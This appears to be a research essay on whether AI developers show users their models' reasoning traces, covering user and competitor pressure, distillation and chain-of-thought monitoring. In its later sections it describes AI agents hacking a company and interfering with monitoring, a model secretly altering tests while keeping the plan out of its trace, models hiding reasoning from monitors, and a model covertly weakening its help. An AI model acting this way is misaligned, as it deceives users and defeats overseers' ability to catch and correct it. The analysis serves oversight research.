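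Users who dislike a model may dislike it for reasons other than its guessing. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the 59% rate, and found them mostly negative. He attributed this mainly to the model often misjudging what the user wants. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". A developer that acted on this feedback would try to make the model follow users' intentions better, and might not change how often it guesses.

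A developer could learn much more by randomly assigning users to versions of the same model that differ only in how readily they admit doubt, then comparing how many users of each version are still subscribed six months later. Differences in price and skill would not confound the results, and users would have time to discover some of the errors. But they would never discover others, so the version that kept the most subscribers might not be the one that served patients best.

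## When has pressure from users or rivals changed what a developer shows?

Without an experiment, the best evidence is what developers did when users complained or a rival showed more. Timing helps tell the two pressures apart. If users complain for months and a company acts only once a rival appears, the rival probably mattered more.

### DeepSeek shows its reasoning

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, ChatGPT users saw only a brief overview of its reasoning. Programmers such as Willison objected immediately. Jackson (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* that OpenAI kept the full reasoning hidden and threatened to ban users who tried to trick the model into revealing it.

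On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that showed its full reasoning trace. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. When OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, it still showed users only an overview of the model's reasoning. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, wrote on Reddit that showing the full trace would lead to distillation, "but we also know people (at least power users) want it". On 6 February, OpenAI gave free and paying users a much more detailed account of o3-mini's reasoning.

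In *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, OpenAI told TechRadar that it made the change because of its users, who it said had found that following the reasoning helped them make decisions and trust the answers. But users had been asking for the change for nearly five months, and OpenAI made it 17 days after R1 came out. The timing suggests that DeepSeek prompted the change, and some users on X thought so too.

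The new display was still a summary. OpenAI said that it kept the raw trace hidden because it was hard to understand. It said the model now reviewed the trace, removed unsafe content, simplified complicated ideas and translated the result into the user's language. Some users complained that they still couldn't see the original. OpenAI had matched the part of R1 that most people would notice without showing the raw trace, which would be the most useful part to a competitor.

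The longer summary helped at least one developer, who tested the models on messy web data for TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1*. The reviewer found o1 slightly better than R1, but when o1 failed, it gave a wrong answer and a vague account of its reasoning. R1's trace showed that one failure came from the separate component that fetched the data, which the reviewer could then fix. With o3-mini's new display, the reviewer could follow how the model valued a portfolio that put $140 a month into seven technology stocks, including which companies it counted and how it found each month's prices. For this kind of work, a detailed summary may be almost as useful as a trace.

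R1 was also cheap, so DeepSeek's success doesn't show that people wanted to read traces. Many of the people who downloaded its app may have wanted a capable free chatbot. By TechTalks' figures, a million output tokens cost $60 with o1 and about $7 to $8 with R1 on US hosts. OpenAI charged $4.40 for o3-mini, so it was competing on price as well as transparency.

R1 probably also affected OpenAI's policy on open weights. On the day o3-mini came out, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness, but added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025)). Six months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss with a visible raw trace, but told the companies running it not to show that trace to their own users.

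### Anthropic shows everything, then less

Anthropic at first went further than OpenAI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in late February 2025, showed its raw thinking. The release came five weeks after R1's, but Anthropic had its own reasons for showing the reasoning, including safety research, so R1's influence is hard to judge.

Anthropic showed Claude's raw thinking for one generation of models. Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 as returning its full thinking and the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, as returning a summary. But Anthropic said that a second model condensed only the longest thought processes, about 5% of them, and that the rest were displayed in full. It said much the same when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

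Later Claude models show less of their reasoning by default. According to Anthropic, programmers using models up to Claude Opus 4.6 now get a summary of the model's reasoning by default, with more detail in the first few lines. From Opus 4.7 onwards, they get a summary only if they request it. Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, and on 16 April Willison added a setting for requesting summaries to his own software for using Claude (*llm-anthropic 0.25*, 2026).

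Anthropic's default went from showing the whole trace to showing none of it in about 14 months. Some customers objected. One commenter wrote in a June 2026 online discussion titled *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output*, "Imagine not being able to read the tokens you are paying for." But nobody seems to have persuaded Anthropic to reverse any of these steps. The gradual pace may have helped Anthropic avoid a reversal, because the first summaries affected only a small share of answers, and each later change removed less than a sudden switch from full traces to none would have.

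Anthropic also warns that several newer models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. The refusal is labeled "reasoning_extraction", so the programmer can see why the model refused, but asking doesn't get around the restriction.

### Google's programmers protest

At its annual conference in May 2025, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw thoughts with summaries in AI Studio, a website where programmers try out its models. The complaint that opened the *Massive Regression* thread received 107 likes, and dozens of people explained what they had lost.

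Most of these users had used the raw thoughts to find out why a prompt had failed. Some also read them for criticism that the answer left out. Gemini's thoughts would include a remark that the user was mistaken and a plan to stay polite, while the answer praised the user's work. These users said the summaries removed the criticism, which is some evidence from practice for Li and colleagues' worry that summaries tidy up the reasoning.

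One user cancelled a Gemini subscription and urged others to "vote with your dollars." Another wrote that DeepSeek R1 was now more valuable to them than Gemini. Google therefore faced both of the pressures Hirschman describes, exit (customers leaving) and voice (customers complaining), and its critics could switch to an open alternative.

Google's replies grew less promising over time. An employee first asked users what they needed the raw thoughts for. The employee who defended the summaries by saying that few people read the thoughts replied next, and called bringing raw thoughts back to AI Studio "something we can explore". VentureBeat identifies this employee as the product manager Logan Kilpatrick. Then a manager for the programmers' service promised early notice of future changes and asked for help in getting the summaries to "just the right amount of detail" (*Massive Regression*),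 but didn't offer to restore the raw thoughts.

Google has not restored the model's full, readable reasoning to its service for programmers. *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of Google's guide, covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash and explains that the service returns only the answer by default. Programmers can ask for a summary, but the full reasoning comes only in encrypted form, which they can pass back to the model without being able to read it.

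Google could still describe the change as a step towards transparency. As Kilpatrick pointed out in *Massive Regression*, Google had removed raw thoughts from its service for programmers some months earlier and left them only in AI Studio. People who had built software on that service had been getting no reasoning at all, so the summaries were an improvement for them. AI Studio users got less from the same announcement, because summaries replaced the raw thoughts.

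Competition from DeepSeek led OpenAI to show more of its models' reasoning in February but didn't stop Google from switching to summaries in May. One likely reason is that OpenAI also showed only summaries by then, so Google was matching its largest commercial rival. Another is that Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models available, so users who switched to R1 would probably have gotten worse answers. R1 also had far more publicity in January than in May. If these explanations are right, an open rival affects what a developer shows mainly while its model is about as good as the developer's. Low readership doesn't explain the difference, since presumably few people read ChatGPT's reasoning in February either.

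### The missing file names

Rivals can train on a model's reasoning traces, but they would learn almost nothing from the names of files on a customer's computer. A dispute over file names is therefore a better test of what users can achieve when a developer has little reason to fear copying.

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software. It reads a customer's files, edits them and runs commands, often for long stretches without help. It used to list each file it opened, but in early 2026 users found that it had begun to collapse the list into a count, such as "Read 3 files". The change may have come in January, since the release notes for version 2.1.20, released on January 27, already mention the collapsed groups (Anthropic, 2026). By mid-February, the press had reported users' complaints.

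Developers wanted to see file names so they could check security, review what the tool had done, and stop it early when it went wrong, according to Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*. In a typical case described by one technology chief, a large company's code may have several files with "payment" in their names that belong to unrelated parts of the business, and Claude can easily start with the wrong ones. Seeing the names let the technology chief catch this within seconds and move on to other work, which a count of three files would not.

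Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that when Claude Code launched, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. Now it often ran for minutes, hours or even days, and the output overwhelmed people. He said Anthropic's staff had tried the shorter display for over a month and most users preferred it, but he accepted that Anthropic had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

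Cherny's solution was to change Claude Code's "verbose mode", which had shown nearly everything. Many critics found it useless because the file names were buried in other output. He made the mode show the names and moved the rest behind a keyboard shortcut. Some users didn't realise that it had changed, and he agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed it. Others understood the change but still objected, because they wanted the names in the ordinary display.

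Anthropic then made the option easier to use, but didn't return the names to the default display. From April 2026, the tool saved the choice in the user's settings file. From version 2.1.181, users could switch the option on with one short command, according to Anthropic's settings guide. An unofficial guide, *UI & Display*, lists a further setting that opens the tool in a default, verbose or "focus" view.

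Restoring the file names would have taken very little work. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, the page for a user-made patch that restores them, says Claude Code already had the names and showed them briefly while reading, then discarded them. According to the page, the original complaint drew 184 reactions on the programming site GitHub. Although the change took little work and gave rivals nothing, only the people who asked for it got an option, while everyone else kept the shorter display.

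That was a reasonable compromise if most users did prefer less output. It also shows why programmers can more easily persuade Anthropic to show file names than raw traces. Anthropic can let anyone turn on file names because only the customer benefits from them, but if it offered raw traces as a setting, rivals could use them too.

Anthropic hid more of Claude Code's reasoning at about the same time. Since version 2.1.69, the tool has left out even the thinking summaries unless the user changes a setting, according to *Claude Code Configuration*. In a second discussion, Cherny wrote that most people didn't look at them and that skipping them made the tool faster. At workshops in London in May, some customers were uneasy that the tool no longer displayed its reasoning while it wrote code for hours or days (Shopifreaks, *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought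 reasoning*, 2026, summarising a Bloomberg report). Cat Wu, the tool's head of product, responded that the system was "incredibly secure".

The two companies' product managers differed on how much users might need to see in the future. Kilpatrick could imagine raw thoughts becoming essential as models did more of their work in the reasoning steps. Cherny thought Anthropic might be able to hide more as models improved and people trusted them more, though he didn't think it could yet.

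### What users did win back

Users have had more success when they wanted the product itself to change. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router, software that sends each question to a faster or a more careful model. It also removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu, and ChatGPT didn't clearly show which model had answered. The router broke on the first day, and Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem far less capable than it was. The loudest complaints were about the loss of GPT-4o, which many people had grown attached to.

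Within about a day, Altman said that paying users could have GPT-4o back and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. GPT-4o returned quickly and stayed until February 2026. On the second promise, OpenAI soon let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes, which gave them more control. But in September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was moving some sensitive conversations to a different model without telling them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. This is much weaker than labeling each answer, because users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask.

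A dispute about Claude Code in spring 2026 is a closer comparison to the one over file names, because both involved the same product and many of the same users. Users complained that the tool had become worse. One analysed records of past sessions and concluded that the depth of Claude's thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February.

Cherny replied that the analysis had probably gone wrong because Claude Code now hid the thinking, so the stored records no longer contained it. But he also described two real changes. From 9 February, the newest model set its own thinking time, and on 3 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting to medium. One user said they lost about a day's work to the lower setting before they discovered it. LeadDev reported that Anthropic later confirmed three engineering mistakes had reduced the tool's quality over seven weeks. Anthropic reversed the decline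 but didn't bring back the thinking summaries by default.

Anthropic thus restored some of the model's effort but not the text that would have helped users monitor it. This makes commercial sense, because a programmer who loses a day's work can describe her loss and has a reason to try a competitor, while one who loses a summary may never find out what she would have learned from it. Hiding the text also made the performance problem harder to diagnose. Users suspected that something was wrong, but they couldn't tell from their best evidence whether the model was thinking less or whether less of its thinking was visible.

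The clearest case of users winning more disclosure came in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Its 319-page system card, which described the model's tests and risks, included a paragraph revealing that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with developing leading AI models. Users saw a notice when Fable passed a risky cybersecurity or biology request to a less powerful model, but they saw none when it weakened its help with AI development, so they could mistake a weakened answer for Fable's best.

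*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports an immediate reaction to the covert limits. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called them "secret sabotage". Critics of Anthropic's closed models objected, as did a former employee and safety researchers who usually support the company. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. About a day after the release, it apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

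*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a fuller statement in which Anthropic said that flagged requests would now go to the older Opus 4.8, with a notice every time, and that programmers would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic explained that it had hidden the limits because people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be sturdier and takes longer to build. The company accepted that extra work but kept the restriction itself, which Willison would have preferred it to drop.

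No rival had to move first, so this is good evidence that criticism alone can change what a developer shows. It helped that the critics were well known and unusually united, and that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release. The hidden limit also gave all of Fable's users a reason to doubt their answers, even if it affected very few of them. A secretly weakened answer is much harder to defend than a missing trace, because it deceives the person who asked rather than just withholding information.

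The protest depended on Anthropic having disclosed the policy. If it had left out the paragraph, outsiders might have taken a long time to discover a limit that affected three requests in 10,000. A company that wanted to avoid such protests could be open with users from the start or write less in its system cards.

### How links became normal

Links to sources have done much better than reasoning traces. Perplexity launched its search chatbot in December 2022 with numbered sources in its answers, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot cited web pages from February 2023. Google released AI Overviews in the US in May 2024. OpenAI added a search feature with links and a list of sources to ChatGPT for paying customers in October 2024 and for free users in December. In March 2025, Claude began to search the web and cite what it found.

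These features quickly reached many people. Perplexity's chief executive said the company had answered 780 million queries in May 2025, and Google reported two billion monthly users of AI Overviews that July. In disclosures required by EU law, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million over the next six. The numbers measure different things, and Google's is the weakest evidence of demand because Google shows overviews whether or not people want them.

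None of these figures shows that people came for the sources, because the links arrived together with up-to-date answers. A language model on its own can't give last night's football score, since its training ended months earlier. It has to search the web, which also gives it pages to link to. OpenAI advertised its feature partly with sports scores, stock prices and news.

Fresh answers were probably the main attraction. People rarely open the links, and on factual questions Search Arena's voters preferred a model that had searched the web even when its citations were hidden. Most people may have come for better answers and then liked the look of the links. A developer could test this by giving some users fresh answers without links and counting how many leave.

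Publishers wanted links as well. In December 2023, OpenAI agreed to pay the German publisher Axel Springer for its articles and to include attribution and links in ChatGPT's answers. Google made the links in AI Overviews more prominent in August 2024, while publishers were complaining about lost visitors. Rivals, users and publishers all created pressure for links, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

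Links also reveal almost nothing about how a model works, since they point to pages that anyone can read. A company can therefore match a rival's links without helping the rival copy its model.

### What the main products show in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now charge programmers for reasoning but show them only a summary of it. OpenAI's newer models can also reuse their reasoning from earlier in a conversation, but programmers can't see that text either.

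Programmers who used OpenAI's o3 complained that it often omitted reasoning summaries even when they had requested detailed ones (*O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*). According to a reply on OpenAI's forum, this was a known problem, particularly when the model had access to tools, and OpenAI had improved its summaries for GPT-5 and planned to do the same for o3. Customers also had to verify their organisation with OpenAI before they could get any summaries.

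Since August 2026, programmers have been able to request short progress updates that some Claude models write between actions, a feature Anthropic is testing. In Anthropic's example, the model reports that a login token never gets refreshed and that it is editing auth.py to fix this. Such updates describe the work well enough for a user to step in but reveal far less than a trace. They would give Claude Code's critics much of what they wanted in February, including the name of the file, although Anthropic hasn't linked the updates to that criticism.

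Anyone who wants the raw trace can still run an open-weight model such as R1 or gpt-oss. Even a full trace from the leading closed models might soon show less than it used to. GPT-6 Astra, which was criticized in September for being less monitorable, appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text, according to safety researchers cited in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race into models that nobody can monitor. If models reason better or more cheaply without writing out their steps, competition would push developers towards less readable reasoning, the opposite of DeepSeek's effect on OpenAI.

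### Pressure from users and pressure from rivals

In the disputes over how much reasoning to show, the clearest case of a major closed product showing more came after a rival's release. Without pressure from a rival, users won notices, settings and repairs, most quickly when a product had become worse or had misled them. None of the companies discussed here restored raw reasoning traces to its main models after removing them.

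Pressure from users and pressure from rivals are partly connected, however. DeepSeek could threaten OpenAI only because some users were willing to leave, and Weil already knew that power users wanted the trace. R1 may have turned a complaint that OpenAI could ignore into a reason for customers to switch.

These cases are also limited to disputes that became public. That would understate users' influence by missing companies that keep a feature because they expect an outcry, and overstate it by missing the many complaints that never reach a journalist and change nothing. With so few cases, one more success like the protest over Fable 5 could considerably change the conclusion about users' influence.

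| Episode | Main source of pressure | What the developer changed | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini, February 2025 | DeepSeek R1, after months of user complaints | Showed a more detailed summary | Raw traces of its hosted models stayed hidden |
| Claude's thinking, 2025–2026 | Users | Restored nothing | Summaries became optional, and progress updates are in testing |
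| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Programmers | Promised early notice and better summaries | Raw thoughts didn't return to the programmers' service |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Users | Brought back GPT-4o and promised to show which model was answering | GPT-4o stayed until February 2026, and users could ask which model was active |
| File names in Claude Code, early 2026 | Programmers | Put the names in verbose mode | The option became easier to use, but the default stayed short |
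| Quality of Claude Code, spring 2026 | Programmers | Reversed the decline | Thinking summaries stayed off by default |
| Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Researchers and developers | Promised a notice for every flagged request | The restriction itself remained |
| Links to sources, 2022–2025 | Rivals, publishers and users who wanted fresh answers | Added links to answers based on web searches | Links became a standard feature |

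## Why do developers withhold reasoning that users ask for?

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it explained why it was hiding the model's reasoning. In a passage Willison quoted, the company said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". It also didn't want users to see "an unaligned chain of thought", meaning reasoning it hadn't trained to follow its rules. Anthropic and Google have since given overlapping reasons. Some of these reasons would justify hiding the reasoning unless a customer asks for it, while others would justify never releasing it.

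### What a rival could learn from a trace

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. In distillation, that text comes from another, usually stronger, model. The student model tries to predict the stronger model's reply and adjusts its parameters to reduce its error:

*error on one reply = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)*

Each *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the stronger model wrote. A longer reply gives the student more predictions to learn from, and a reply that includes the working gives it predictions about each step.

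An example in Anthropic's guide for programmers asks Claude to find the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462. A student model trained only on the answer, 21, could memorise it without learning anything else. Claude's displayed reasoning shows the three divisions that lead to 21, and a student model trained on thousands of similar examples could learn the method. The displayed text is only a summary, but on a short problem a summary can still reveal the method. On a long problem, it leaves out most of the false starts and corrections, which may be what a rival developer most wants to copy.

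A rival may not need many traces. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* describes a model whose reasoning improved notably after training on fewer than 920 examples, and which beat models that had learned to reason by trial and error alone. But that model had no previous training in reasoning. A company that already has a good reasoning model would probably gain less from a few hundred examples, and small models don't always benefit from a strong model's long traces.

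In February 2026, all three leading US developers reported that other companies were trying to copy their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google said it detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways around its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

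Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail on distillation. It attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, mostly to copy Claude's skill at coding and using tools. Moonshot made over 3.4 million, with similar aims, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek sought Claude's reasoning from the start, but made only about 150,000 exchanges, roughly 1% of the total.

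Most of this copying therefore seems to have relied on Claude's answers and actions, which Anthropic can't hide from its customers. Hiding traces may still offer significant protection, since the copiers may have settled for answers because they couldn't get the traces, and a student model may learn more from one good trace than from a hundred answers. Anthropic was also using the figures to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so it had a reason to stress the threat.

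Outside experts disagree about how much rivals gain from distillation. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, call the reasoning "perhaps most valuable of all" to a copier, but they say the overall benefit of distillation is unclear, because another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a company's own training. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that losing access to American models wouldn't slow those companies much.

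Rivals can also train on the outputs of open-weight models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, points out that the best of these models are now good enough to learn from, and may be easier to learn from because anyone can modify them. A closed developer that hides its traces therefore protects only what rivals couldn't learn from an open model's traces.

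Publishing traces therefore hurts a developer only to the extent that they help rivals more than its answers already do. Suppose a developer loses $50 million for every month sooner that a rival catches up, and that rivals save two months by training on its answers and summaries. If raw traces would save them a third month, publishing would cost the developer $50 million, not $150 million. The invented chatbot company from earlier, which stood to lose $36 million a year in subscriptions by hiding its traces, would still hide them. If the traces would save rivals only two extra weeks, publishing would cost about $25 million, and the company would do better to publish. Nobody has published an estimate of this extra help, and developers may not know it either.

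### Length, delay and clutter

Raw traces can be very long, and most people don't read them. Sending one before the answer also delays the start of the answer. These are good reasons to leave the trace out of an ordinary chat window, but a developer could still offer it as an option. Anthropic already lets programmers choose between a summary, short progress updates and no reasoning text. Adding the raw trace as a fourth choice would create no clutter for people who didn't select it.

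It would also need less computing than a summary does, because no second model would have to rewrite the trace.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes some products harder to use. A model that works in several steps often needs its earlier reasoning, so Anthropic and Google have programmers send back an encrypted copy they can't read. OpenAI built a new programming interface, which Goedecke, a software engineer, regards as mainly a workaround for the company's decision to hide the reasoning. OpenAI advertised it as faster and easier. Goedecke doesn't object to the secrecy, but he thinks OpenAI should have admitted why programmers needed the interface.

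Readability is a better argument for summaries, and it may be getting stronger. In October 2026, OpenAI published an account of AI agents that had interfered with its monitoring, and printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own reasoning. Davies and Bearman presume it added these because readers would have struggled with the original. The patient asking about ibuprofen might also learn more from such an interpretation than from a raw trace full of odd shorthand. But OpenAI could show customers both versions, as it did in its account.

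### Text the company wouldn't publish as an answer

Developers train a model's answers to be polite and safe, but they have generally tried not to train its reasoning trace this way. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), which introduced the visible traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, warned that the reasoning would sound more detached than Claude's answers and might include "incorrect, misleading, or half-baked thoughts". A trace can also contain dangerous details that the answer leaves out. People trying to get around a model's safeguards could study its traces to plan their next attempt.

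Anthropic dealt with these risks by hiding part of a trace when it contained potentially harmful material, for example about weapons or cyberattacks, and telling the user that the rest was unavailable. It expected to do this rarely. A company therefore doesn't have to withhold every trace because some contain dangerous content, although any filter will miss some passages, and those could do more harm if they come from a more capable model.

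Filters are less useful against embarrassment, because almost anything can embarrass a company in the right context. Suppose the patient's chatbot produces a reasoning trace saying that her kidney disease is mild and that another warning would only annoy her, then tells her to take ibuprofen. If she is harmed, her lawyer could use that trace to argue that the system had identified the danger and ignored it. Hiding the trace from her would keep it off social media but not necessarily out of court, since a judge could order the company to hand over its records. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't mention lawsuits when they explained their decisions, so we can only guess how much liability influenced them.

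OpenAI advises companies that run gpt-oss to hide its raw reasoning traces from users. Hiding them does nothing to prevent distillation, because any rival can download gpt-oss and generate as many traces as it likes. The advice is therefore some evidence that OpenAI is concerned about what the traces contain, as well as about rivals copying its models.

### How showing a trace could spoil it

OpenAI's most unusual argument is that hiding traces from users helps ensure that they accurately reflect the model's reasoning. Developers read traces, mostly with the help of other models, to catch misbehaviour, and this works only if models write down what they are planning. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI later said its trace-monitoring system would probably have caught the agents if it had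 been running.

Suppose the developer shows every trace to users, and the patient reads, "She is probably exaggerating the pain." She posts a screenshot, other people find similar lines, and the company wants the model to stop producing them. The easiest remedy is to train the model against them. A second model, called a grader, gives a low score to any trace that contains such a remark, and training makes low-scoring text rarer. The model could improve its score by taking patients' pain seriously, or by continuing to dismiss it without writing that down. In the second case, a researcher who later searched the traces for signs that the model dismisses patients would find nothing.

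An invented example shows why a bigger penalty doesn't solve the problem. A model earns 1 point in training whenever its computer code passes a set of tests. Its honest attempts pass 30% of the time, but it can always pass by secretly altering the tests. The developer deducts a penalty whenever the trace mentions cheating:

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.3 |
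| Cheats and writes the plan in its trace | 1 − penalty |
| Cheats without writing the plan down | 1 |

With a penalty above 0.7, an honest attempt scores better than open cheating, but silent cheating scores best whatever the penalty is. To change that, the developer would have to penalise the cheating itself, which it may have been relying on the trace to detect. This danger is greatest for misbehaviour that takes little thought, because a model that needs to work out a complicated plan in writing will find it harder to keep the plan out of the trace.

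OpenAI concluded in 2024 that it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". Such training damages the trace, but a company can show the trace without training on it. Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning and left it out of the training that shapes Claude's character. A company that takes this approach has to avoid training on the trace even when people post many screenshots of it.

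Keeping reasoning traces out of training may be harder than it sounds. If people rate an answer while the trace is on their screen, some will give it a lower rating because of a rude line in the trace. A developer that trains on those ratings is indirectly training on the trace, without having decided to. It could avoid this by collecting ratings only from people who hadn't seen the trace, though it would lose some feedback.

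A summary can also separate the text users see from the text overseers read. Anthropic says the model doing the thinking never receives the summary. The company can therefore make its summaries as pleasant as it likes without affecting the trace. This addresses the safety worry, but only by giving users the polished summary and keeping the better evidence inside the company.

Some customers don't want polished reasoning. The programmers who protested against Gemini's summaries valued the raw thoughts partly because they included criticism that the answers left out. A developer could sell rough, untrained traces to such customers, but it would have to keep out rivals posing as customers. To prevent distillation, Wildeford and Bearman recommend that developers check the identity of heavy users. The same checks could help a developer decide whom to trust with raw traces.

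### Grading the traces by accident

OpenAI hid reasoning traces from users but still trained on some of them by accident. In 2026, the company disclosed that graders had been able to read the traces of several recent models during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns scores for its work. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how OpenAI built a tool to detect this kind of error and found it in earlier training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing traces to graders in 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

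Neither company was showing users the raw traces of these models, so user complaints about unpleasant reasoning can't explain the errors. OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Its graders gave similar scores whether or not they could read the trace, and results on a test of how easily a monitor could catch misbehaviour stayed steady over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that its score on this test was unaffected.

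Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, mostly agreed. Its reviewer said the investigation had removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused, but gave an example of harm it could have missed. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time. Since 1.5% of all attempts were affected, this would happen in 15 attempts per million. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish, while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same and its test results hardly changed. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed this sort of evidence at roughly 3%.

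Even then, the traces would probably reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out. The developer would mainly lose early evidence that something was wrong with the model's aims.

Whether fifteen in a million matters depends on how many attempts the training included, a number OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI did report several experiments in which grading did not change various features of the traces, such as how confident they sounded. All but one involved more affected attempts than any of the released models had. The reviewer found this convincing for those features but wanted similar experiments on whether models stop admitting to bad aims. A reader who assumed that OpenAI had picked its evidence to look good would need much more evidence.

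Even if a company hides its traces and never grades them, even by accident, they could still become less informative. According to the review, training a model's answers can also change how it reasons, and a new model trained on an older one's outputs may pick up its habits.

In 2025, Anthropic also raised what it called a much more speculative possibility, that a model that learned during training that people would see its reasoning might deliberately hide some of it. To do this, a model would have to be able to control what it writes in its trace. Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra has substantially more of this control than OpenAI's earlier models. Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more than the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, while Gemini 4 Argon has no more than Gemini 3.1 Pro once the length of the trace is taken into account. Having this control doesn't mean that a model uses it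 to deceive. But OpenAI has warned that if models reshaped their reasoning when they knew someone was monitoring it, safety tests could make them look safer than they are. Keeping the trace from users wouldn't remove that risk, because the developer's own monitors would still be reading it.

### Publishing measurements instead of traces

If developers won't show raw traces to everyone, they could still publish evidence of how informative the traces are. Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest proposed this in July 2026 at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Davies and Guest asked developers to give qualified outsiders access to the traces and to publish four indicators. The November version, which Davies wrote with Bearman, specifies them more fully and compares them with what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October:

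| Indicator | What the developer would publish | What the three companies disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the traces, from 0 to 4 | Partial for all three |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning | Partial for all three |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system misses | Partial for all three |
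| Uplift | How much better a monitor does when it can read the trace | Full for all three |

Uplift is the easiest to show with numbers:

*uplift = share caught using actions and trace − share caught using actions alone*

If a monitor catches 60% of harmful behaviour from a model's actions alone, and 85% when it can also read the trace, the uplift is 25 percentage points. A fall towards zero could mean that the traces had become less informative or that monitors had become better at judging actions. The other indicators would help distinguish between these explanations.

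At least one leading developer had reported each indicator, so publishing all four should be feasible, as the ICML version stressed. But in the November audit, uplift was the only indicator on which any company earned full marks. A "partial" mark typically means that a company covered one kind of task, used one method or published only a summary. The companies also run different tests, so a hospital choosing between Claude and Gemini couldn't use the published scores to tell which has more informative traces.

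Publishing these scores would give rivals very little to train on. Toner made a similar point to the senators about information on risks in general. She thinks it overlaps little with the trade secrets companies need to protect, and that companies shouldn't use worries about copying as an excuse to withhold it. Fear of distillation is therefore a much better reason to hide the traces than to hide measurements of them.

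Outsiders would still need the traces to check the scores, and Google has said it may give them access if an assessment requires it. Davies and Bearman also ask developers to give assessors relevant details of a model's design, because some designs let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share design information that matters for a risk assessment but worries about leaks.

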